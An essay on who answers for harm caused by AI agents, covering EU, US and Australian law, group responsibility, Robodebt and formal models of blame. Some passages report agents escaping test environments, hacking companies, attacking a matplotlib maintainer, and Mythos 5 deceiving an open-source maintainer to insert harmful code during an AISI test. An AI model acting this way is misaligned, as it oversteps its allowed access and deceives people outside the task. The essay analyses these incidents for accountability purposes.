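The EU has chosen strict and joint liability for defective products. Its new directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The final text from the Council of the EU defines software as a product. The manufacturer is liable for the whole product, and the maker of a defective component is also liable. The neighbour could therefore claim full compensation from the heating agent's developer or, if the language model inside it was defective, from the model's developer. No contract between the companies can reduce what they owe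 her.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can still try to disprove it.

Matthias's programmer, who says that the machine learned its behaviour after release, would have a weaker excuse here. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective, and a manufacturer that still controls the software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, though member states may remove this defence for some products.

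The directive, however, compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes property and data used only for work. It also does not cover money that an agent sends to the wrong place. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving losses from an AI agent with the customer. The directive would not change who bears such a loss.

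A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product liability, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the proposal.

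Colorado has written a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but only for discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault, the employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The developer owes nothing if the employer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that contracts which shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else are void. The Act creates no new joint and several liability, so if the developer goes bankrupt, the applicant could lose $30,000 unless other law provides a way to recover it.

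Federal law leaves larger gaps. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable was "the best way to guarantee safety". But the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent. This requirement matters because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies, as *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent may do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

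Model developers benefit most from this uncertainty. They can argue that the deployer chose the agent's task and permissions. American courts disagree on whether software is a product, and they usually refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law has no rule for dividing the loss when several companies' agents were involved. In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further, because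 a developer could be liable even if it had been careful.

### Dogs, wolves and companies without people

All these rules require a defendant. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, sorts AI agents by how easily the law can find a defendant. He rates agents on how dangerous they are and how domesticated they are, meaning how closely a responsible party controls them (*Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Harvard Gazette, 2026).

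Weinstock compares AI systems to animals according to how much harm they can do and whether they have an identifiable owner. Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour, is a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay in 2024 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Military AI is a pitbull, dangerous but owned. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer is a fox, and an agent with no identifiable owner that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet is a wolf. Weinstock expects true wolves to appear when agents give orders to other agents through so many layers that nobody can connect the last one to a person.

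He and his colleagues looked for models in old English law, including the Charter of the Forest of 1217. Under the Charter, people who kept dogs in the royal forests had to pay a fine of three shillings unless they had three claws cut from one of each dog's forefeet, so that it could not chase the king's deer. Much like the market access rule, this imposed a precaution on owners in advance. Under the common law, someone who keeps a wolf is liable for whatever it does, even if it has always been tame, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

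The classification helps courts decide how strict to be, but it can make an agent look ownerless when its owner is hiding. The matplotlib agent, for example, had an operator, who came forward anonymously. Unlike a wild wolf, which never had an owner, every AI agent was started by somebody or created by an agent that somebody started. A court should therefore ask who released an agent before accepting that it is a wolf.

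Weinstock suggests that agents carry identification, much as a dog wears a collar, and that a bank's website refuse entry to any agent without it. Srinivasan also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, along with a log of every handover between agents. Her proposal would connect each agent to its developer, but Shambaugh needed the operator's name, so useful identification would have to include both. The US standards institute NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026.

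The bank could also require proof of insurance, as many countries do for drivers, to protect victims when an owner cannot pay. But insurers rely on accidents happening independently, and thousands of agents built on the same model may make the same mistake on the same day.

A more radical proposal is to let agents own property and appear in court themselves. Weinstock compares this to incorporation, since a company is also a legal person without being human. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but more than 150 experts objected and the Commission did not pursue the idea. Legal personality could give the victim of a wolf someone to sue. But it would let a company put its riskiest agent into a legal shell with no money, so it would make sense only with compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve.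 Even if the agent could then pay compensation, the humans who set it up would have less reason to be careful.

### Who pays for the refund

The shop still owes the right Anna Keller 4,000 euros. Its debt comes from the sale, and paying a stranger does not settle it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent or find out which agent made the mistake.

The shop can ask the other Anna Keller to return the money, since she had no right to it. If she has spent it or refuses, the shop may turn to the vendor of the payments agent, but that claim depends on their contract. If the vendor promised to match each account with the order, it probably owes the shop the loss. If it promised only to check that the account exists, its agent did what the shop paid for. Banks in the euro area must now offer to check the recipient's name against the account, but here the name was correct.

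The shop cannot claim under the EU's product liability directive, because its loss is purely financial and it is not a natural person. The developer of the orchestrator's language model will probably pay nothing. A lawsuit over 4,000 euros could easily cost more than it recovers, so the shop will most likely absorb the loss. If such losses become common, the shop may demand a better check from the vendor or buy from a competitor, as defenders of markets would predict. But once Anna Keller has her money, she has little left to sue for, and no court will make anyone explain to her what went wrong.

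## Holding the organisation or group responsible

Most people would accept that the shop, rather than one of its managers, owes Anna Keller 4,000 euros. It is less clear whether the shop can also deserve blame. A philosopher who believes in group responsibility can blame the shop even if each manager made only a small, excusable mistake. A sceptic would reply that a shop is only people, rules and equipment, and that only the people can be at fault.

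Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. A company seems able to meet them, since its board can read evidence that a product is dangerous, conclude that selling it would be wrong, and withdraw it. The obvious objection is that the directors do all the judging, so "the company's judgement" is shorthand for theirs.

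### A decision that every member rejects

Pettit answers the objection with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a three-person committee at the shop must decide whether to let the agents pay refunds without human approval. The members agree to allow this only if the search finds the right customer, the payments agent would block a payment to the wrong account, and the shop could recover money sent by mistake.

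| Member | Search is reliable | Wrong accounts are blocked | Money is recoverable | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

If the committee votes on each condition and follows the results, it launches the system even though all three members think it shouldn't. If it votes directly on the launch, it refuses, but it can't give a coherent reason because it has accepted every condition for going ahead. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described this problem in courts with several judges, and Pettit extended it to groups in general.

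Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can solve this problem if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question. When questions are connected like those in the table, any such procedure will sometimes give the group incomplete or inconsistent answers. A group could avoid this by letting one person decide everything. Otherwise it will usually have to let some answers follow from others, even when its members disagree with the result. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that such a group forms judgements of its own, which nobody could discover by polling the members one question at a time.

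If the system then pays a stranger, each committee member can truthfully say that she thought the launch was a mistake. Pettit worries that blaming only individuals would leave some blame unassigned, and that people could exploit this by setting up organisations to do harm that none of them is fully responsible for. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution failed because the law then required proof that a sufficiently senior person was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and British prosecutors can now charge an organisation when gross failures in how its senior managers run it cause a death.

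Critics reply that the members remain responsible for their own votes and for the voting rule. The three committee members chose to base the decision on the conditions. They could have noticed that they all disagreed with the result and voted again. Member A, who thought the search was unreliable, could also have warned the director.

This reply is strong for three people in a room, who can all see what their votes add up to, but weaker for a company with thousands of employees, where nobody sees the combined result and people who left years ago may have written the rules. Pettit thinks the group can be responsible, but he doesn't deny that its members are also responsible for their part. The dilemma supports his claim that a group's decision can differ from what its members believe, but it doesn't excuse anyone who could have stopped the decision.

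Software can produce a similar result without a vote. The refund passed every check and still went to the wrong person. The shop can be at fault for this even if no AI system is a moral agent, because its own people decided that those checks were enough. The shop differs in this way from the responsible collectives of humans and machines that Llorca Albareda discusses.

### Ways for a group to answer

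A group that is held responsible still needs a way to explain its decisions. One option is to make a team answer for a whole system, or for a week's output, because nobody could review every decision. A regulator would then ask what error rate the team accepted, how it looked for errors and what it changed when it found them. The team has to choose its checks carefully. If one refund in a batch of 1,000 goes to the wrong person, a random check of 100 has only a 10% chance of finding it. Checking every refund where two customers share a name would work much better. A low error rate doesn't explain to a customer why their money went missing, so the team must also be able to reconstruct individual cases.

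In joint sign-off, several people must approve a system before launch. This can add scrutiny, but each signer may assume that the others have checked properly. It works better if each signature covers something specific. At the shop, an engineer could sign for the search and a manager for the refund limit, but someone would also have to sign for how the two work together, since that is where the refund went wrong.

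Authority can also overlap between organisations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric systems, in which several bodies make decisions in the same area without answering to a single head. In her research on American police in the 1970s, small and medium-sized departments generally served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, though it made sense for them to share services such as crime laboratories. When authority overlaps, someone who gets no answer from one body can go to another. Anna Keller could complain to the shop, a consumer organisation or a data protection authority. But each body may assume that another is dealing with the problem, or may have to rely on what the organisation chooses to tell it.

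Aviation separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. People say more when their words are less likely to be used to punish them. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Crimes are not protected. In Bovens's terms, the pilots supply the explanation without facing the consequences. An organisation can take on some of those consequences by compensating victims and paying for repairs, so blame-free investigation works well with group responsibility.

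### Robodebt

Australia's government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from about July 2015 to November 2019. The system used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. It took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would divide her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year and treat her income as A$1,000 in each. If she could not explain the difference, it recorded a debt.

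Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme continued even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt.

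In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also found "venality, incompetence and cowardice", according to QLS Proctor, a legal magazine.

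The Royal Commission traced how a legal warning was lost before the proposal reached Cabinet. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which was based on what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. Cabinet approved the proposal, which did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

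The state as a whole meets Pettit's conditions fairly well. It had the legal advice and the tribunal's decisions, and it could have stopped the scheme at any time. But ministers wanted the savings, and the papers that reached Cabinet were false, so the launch was not a discursive dilemma, in which honest votes add up to a result nobody wants. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the submission (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). An account that blamed only "the system" would have left out his conduct.

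Ostrom's overlapping authorities were present too, though they do little good if the organisation can give them false information. The departments could question each other, the tribunal heard appeals, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. But the departments could ignore the tribunal's reasoning when handling other people's cases, and the NACC found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

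### What the state paid and what happened to officials

The state cancelled or refunded debts and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The broadcaster SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The compensation averages A$3,800 per claimant, before a A$35 million commission for the company that funded the lawsuit. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028 for individually assessed payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

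No single official could have paid such sums, which is a good practical reason to hold the organisation liable. But the settlement comes from public money, so the people who designed Robodebt contribute no more to it than other taxpayers, some of whom were the scheme's victims.

Officials faced much smaller consequences. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. AAP's *Robodebt officials lost their way and broke the rules* reports that the inquiry concluded no single person was accountable for the scheme. Two of the 12, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had headed the Department of Human Services. Leon said she stood by what she had done to obtain definitive legal advice and end the programme.

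The penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions, but officials who had resigned or retired escaped them, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry report*. The two former heads could not be sanctioned either. If they seek work with the public service within five years, they must disclose the findings when asked. In APSC's *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner*, the commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, apologised and wrote that the service "takes responsibility for its actions".

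The NACC investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission: five officials and Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 it found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and none by the other four. Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to notice that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Their key admissions during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

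The rules protecting witnesses helped NACC establish what happened in the Robodebt scheme, but they also made it harder to punish anyone for it. The Greens complained that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since public findings of corruption and misconduct damage careers.

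Robodebt also gives supporters of group responsibility a reason to keep investigating individuals. The first settlement came when little was public about what particular officials had known. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, which let claimants allege that senior officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully, and that the state was vicariously liable for them. This evidence about individuals led the state to settle for almost five times as much as before, although no court ruled on whether those officials were guilty.

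### A test that reached real people

Responsibility is harder to assign when more than one organisation shares a decision. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents through a computer security challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten runs an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

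AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled this. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had misconfigured the task in some runs. But it noted that agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

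*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Later that month, AISI (2026) accepted that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

Anthropic's first response emphasised the testing. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely. By October it was more direct about the model, accepting in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored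 Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

This required both organisations, because AISI chose the conditions and Anthropic trained the model. Neither could explain it alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who investigated for AISI, suspect in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Anthropic's safety training carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. They add that testing this would require detailed information about the training process. AISI and Anthropic did share their findings, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted records.

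### Who could question the institute and Anthropic

The two organisations explained a good deal in public, and AISI identified causes without assigning blame, much as an air accident investigator would. But AISI was investigating its own test, whereas official air crash investigators are normally independent of the airline. For an outside view, AISI is giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to the records. METR can publish criticism that damages reputations, but it can't impose fines or compel anyone to testify.

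METR also has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access to records and staff, but the agreement covers other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. It first ran for eight weeks and could be extended only with Anthropic's consent, so Anthropic, the actor in Bovens's terms, helps decide how long METR, the forum, may ask questions.

Parliament has more power over AISI because ministers answer to it for government bodies, but using that power can be slow. On 7 September, Liam Byrne complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not about the incident, but members who want to question AISI about its tests could face the same delay.

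Britain has less control over Anthropic, an American company that takes part in testing voluntarily. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Under that system, a developer that dislikes a tester's questions can stop submitting models. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive would have little to sue for, because the attempt failed. GitHub, which hosts the project, could enforce its terms of service, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agent left behind.

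No outside body appears to have penalised either organisation. Both have accounted for the incident more fully than the matplotlib agent's anonymous operator did for that agent's attack, but they did so largely by choice.

### The shop answers as a whole

If the shop takes responsibility as a group, it owes Anna Keller an apology and an explanation in its own name, as well as her 4,000 euros. She should not have to learn how many agents it uses or which company made the payments agent. The shop could put the two managers and an engineer who understands the search in charge of the whole refund system. They would answer together to the director for each week's refunds, and their contract would have to require the vendor to give them its logs.

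When the shop investigates the misdirected payment, it should promise not to punish honest mistakes. The manager who wrote the policy could then admit that he never considered what would happen if two customers had the same name, and the team could fix the rule. The promise should not cover concealment. If the engineer had reported that the search mixed up customers, and the manager had removed that warning from the launch proposal, the manager would be personally accountable for removing it.

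One member of the team should also have the job of writing to Anna Keller. Otherwise each may assume a colleague has done it, and she will still be waiting for an explanation.

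## Can responsibility go missing in principle?

If two managers and an engineer are jointly accountable for a misdirected refund, their shares of the responsibility might always add up to the whole, or part of the responsibility might belong to nobody, however carefully the shop investigates. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have modeled this problem mathematically and reached different conclusions, mostly because they measure different things.

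### What one vote is worth

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure how responsible one person is for a joint result. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other people who would have had to act differently for her act to decide the outcome.

A supporter's degree of responsibility for a candidate's win is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to switch before that supporter's vote could change the result. In a 6–5 win, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 win, k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6, as Chockler (2016) explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*. For a 1001–0 win, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives 1/501.

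| Result | Others who must switch first | Degree for each supporter | Sum for all supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | about 1.8 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | about 2 |

The degrees don't add up to one, and they don't need to. Any of the six voters in the close election could have changed the result, and none has a lower degree because the other five could have too. The refund resembles the close election, because the retrieval agent, the vendor and the manager who set the limit could each have prevented the payment alone. Each has a degree of 1, but this is responsibility only in the sense of being a cause, which software can be.

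Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what a person knew. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A manager who thought his refund limit had a 1% chance of letting a wrong payment through would have a degree of blame of about 0.01.

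The degree of responsibility also depends on which alternatives count as possible. Suppose one shareholder has 1,000 votes and another has one, and they vote the same way. The second shareholder's degree is 1/2 if the first could have split her votes 500–500, because his vote would then have decided the result, but it is 0 if she had to cast them as a block. Someone therefore has to judge what people could realistically have done before applying the formula.

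### When nobody had a safer choice

Even if people's degrees of responsibility for an outcome need not add up to one, they could all be zero. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) examine whether people can bring about an outcome together without any of them being responsible for it, which they call a "responsibility void". In their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is capable of acting as a moral agent, her act helped cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to it. She had such an opportunity if another option would have made her less likely to contribute.

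A responsibility void requires that no one involved had a safer choice. Suppose two engineers must each restart a server on Monday or Tuesday, and the shop's website will fail if they pick the same day. They can't contact each other, and neither has any reason to think the other favors either day. Both pick Monday. Each helped cause the failure, but picking Tuesday would have carried the same 50% risk.

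The void disappears if either engineer could have telephoned the other or waited until Wednesday, or if a manager could have assigned the days and didn't. A void exists only if nobody who contributed, including the people who set up the situation, had a safer option, so voids are rare outside examples built to produce them. Braham and van Hees therefore think some philosophers are too quick to find a shortfall of responsibility "in principle". They criticize Pettit, among others, because the members of a committee caught in his discursive dilemma could usually have voted differently.

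Matthias's self-steering vehicle on Mars is a harder case because its operator gave no command that she could have withheld. But somebody chose to send it, and might have sent a slower or better-tested vehicle. If no safer option existed and the mission was worth the risk, no one may be responsible, but then it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently.

Braham and van Hees (2018) show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, a group without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. One of the shop's managers may be responsible for the fact that nobody approved the payment, and the vendor for the fact that nobody matched the account to the order. Anna Keller can get an explanation of each fact, but she may find nobody responsible for the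 whole event.

### Why some proofs require a dictator

Gaps appear much more easily under a stricter test, which holds people responsible only if they could at some point have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen. Suppose three managers vote openly, one after another, on whether to launch the refund system, and the majority decides. All three vote yes. If the first had voted no, the other two could still have approved the launch. If the second had voted no, the third could still have approved it. By the time the third voted, the decision was made. None of them could have guaranteed that the launch would not happen, so the test holds none of them responsible.

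If only someone with such a guarantee is responsible, nobody is responsible for this launch. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that for yes-or-no decisions with full information, the only procedure that never leaves such a gap is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group agrees on one person who then decides. When members lack some information, gap-free procedures still lie between two kinds of elected dictatorship. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves a similar result for the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible for the same outcome. In a group of two, one person must decide alone to prevent this, and a larger group needs an elected dictatorship.

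Whether these theorems show that one human must be in charge depends heavily on what counts as being responsible. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the three managers has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one colleague would have had to switch before that manager's vote mattered. Under Braham and van Hees's test, each probably had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing, by voting no. The vote leaves a responsibility gap only under the strictest of the three tests, and few people would excuse a manager for voting for a dangerous system just because her colleagues might have outvoted her.

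The dictatorship result also covers both possible answers, yes and no. If the shop worries only about payments it shouldn't make, a director with a veto is enough to prevent a gap, even if she can't force a payment through, because she could have stopped any of them. The result does not hold when there are three options. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* gives an example with "yes", "no" and "maybe" in which one member can block any single outcome, nobody can impose one, and no gap arises.

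### Shares that are too small to motivate anyone

The economics of teams gives a different reason to doubt that responsibility should add up to one. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members are tempted to leave the work to each other. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, attributes the problem to the assumption that only the team's total output is visible, so nobody's pay can depend on her own contribution.

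Suppose two team members put in efforts e₁ and e₂ and together produce e₁ + e₂. An effort of e costs the member who makes it e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. More effort is worthwhile until the next bit costs as much as it produces, which happens at an effort of 1. If both members work that hard, they produce 2 at a total cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1.

If they share the output equally, each receives only half of what her extra effort produces, so she stops at an effort of 1/2. Together they produce 1, at a cost of 1/8 each, and the surplus falls to 0.75. An unequal split reduces the surplus further. For example, if one member keeps everything, she puts in an effort of 1, her colleague puts in none, and the surplus is 0.5.

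As Rasmusen (1987) restates the theorem, no contract that gives all of the output to the team's members can make them choose the efficient effort. Each member has full reason to work only if she loses the full value of whatever she fails to produce. In a team of two, each member would therefore have to lose one unit when one unit is missing, for a total of two. But if they simply divide what they produce, their combined loss is only one unit.

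An outsider can impose the rest of the penalty. Suppose someone who does none of the work lets the two members keep the whole output, 1 each, if it reaches 2, but takes all of it if it falls short. If one member puts in an effort of 1, the other receives 1 for doing the same, less her effort cost of 1/2. With any less effort she receives nothing, so she does her full part. The threat is enough to keep output at 2, so the outsider takes none of it.

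The scheme is fragile. If each member expects the other to do nothing, neither will start, since one person alone would have to put in effort worth 2 to earn a reward of 1. The outsider also profits when the team fails, so she must not be able to cause the failure. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that group rewards and punishments solve the problem if effort is all that matters, but that members may also know things the others don't. The cyclist Mark Cavendish complained that his managers once had the team support an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish himself was strong. The managers would not have learned whom to support by punishing the whole team for losing.

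Holmström's theorem calls for an outsider who holds the whole team to its result. This is often a reason to put one person in charge, but the outsider need not be one human. Holmström suggests that the need for an outsider gives an advantage to firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers, and those owners may be thousands of shareholders. A regulator that fines a whole company can have a similar effect. If good logs record what each person contributed, the shop can reward and penalise people individually, and may not need the outsider.

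### A theorem about people and agents in a loop

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, presented a theorem about groups of humans and AI agents. It says that if the agents are autonomous enough, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can satisfy four axioms for every type of outcome:

- *Attributability*: a person or agent can bear responsibility for an outcome only if it had a causal effect on it.
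- *Foreseeability bound*: a share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability with which its bearer could have predicted the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to one.

The theorem applies only when a human and an AI agent belong to the same feedback loop, in which each member's output influences the next and the last member's output influences the first. Suppose the shop's supervising manager changes the refund limit every morning. One agent decides which returns to accept under that limit, another forecasts what they will cost, and the manager uses the forecast to set the next limit. These three form a loop. Anna Keller's refund did not involve one, because the managers had set the rules beforehand and no human responded to the agents before the refund was paid.

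Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy as the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that no member of a loop can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy of its least autonomous agent. To predict the outcome, each member would have to predict an agent whose reasoning is partly hidden. The agents face the same limit, because each depends on reactions from the others that it can't predict.

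If both agents in the shop's loop have an autonomy of 0.8, each of the three members can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 0.2, and so can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.6. The remaining 0.4 stays unassigned, because nobody outside the loop had a causal effect on the outcome. For a loop of n members, the total falls below one whenever autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.67 for three members.

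According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, more audits would not help, because an audit afterwards doesn't change what anyone could have foreseen. Making the agents more predictable would help, but under their definition of autonomy it would also make the agents less autonomous. An organisation above the threshold has to reduce the agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or hold someone more responsible than her causal role or foresight justifies.

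### Why the shares need not add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness partly by citing joint and several liability. This is odd evidence for completeness, because if three companies are each liable for 100% of a loss, their shares add up to three, even though the victim can collect only once. The six voters who decided a 6–5 election also have degrees of responsibility that add up to six. And in Holmström's team, everyone works too little because the shares add up to one.

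If there is no fixed amount of responsibility to hand out, a total of 0.6 doesn't mean that 0.4 is missing. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom that requires the shares to add up to some lower figure. If that figure is 0.6, the shop's loop barely satisfies it. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, a view they connect with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. A shop that answers for its refunds as a group therefore avoids the problem.

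The foreseeability bound is also weaker than it looks. Strict liability doesn't require foreseeability. As a moral principle, the bound gives strange results even when no machine is involved. Suppose a man leaves a gas tap open in his workshop, knowing this creates a 1% chance of an explosion. The workshop explodes, and nobody else contributed. Under the bound, he can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, so nobody bears the other 99%.

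Tibebu and Shemtaga derive the bound partly from the tort law principle that liability should rise with the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. In the workshop that probability is 100%, but their formula instead uses the chance beforehand that the harm would occur. Chockler and Halpern would also give the man a low degree of blame, but a degree of responsibility of 1, and they don't require degrees of blame to add up to a fixed total.

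The workshop also undermines the claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned below the threshold, because the axioms conflict there even though it has no agents and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove their claim by assuming that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least one, which is false whenever a few people cause something unlikely.

Likely outcomes raise the opposite problem. Suppose the shop's loop exceeds its budget for returns in 19 weeks out of 20. The manager can predict next week's overrun from past weeks with a probability of 0.95, without knowing anything about what the agents believe. Tibebu and Shemtaga's lemma wrongly limits her to 0.2. A formula in their appendix adds whatever a member can learn about the agents to the outcome's overall probability, but the lemma leaves out the overall probability. If it is included, the manager alone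 could bear nearly all of the responsibility.

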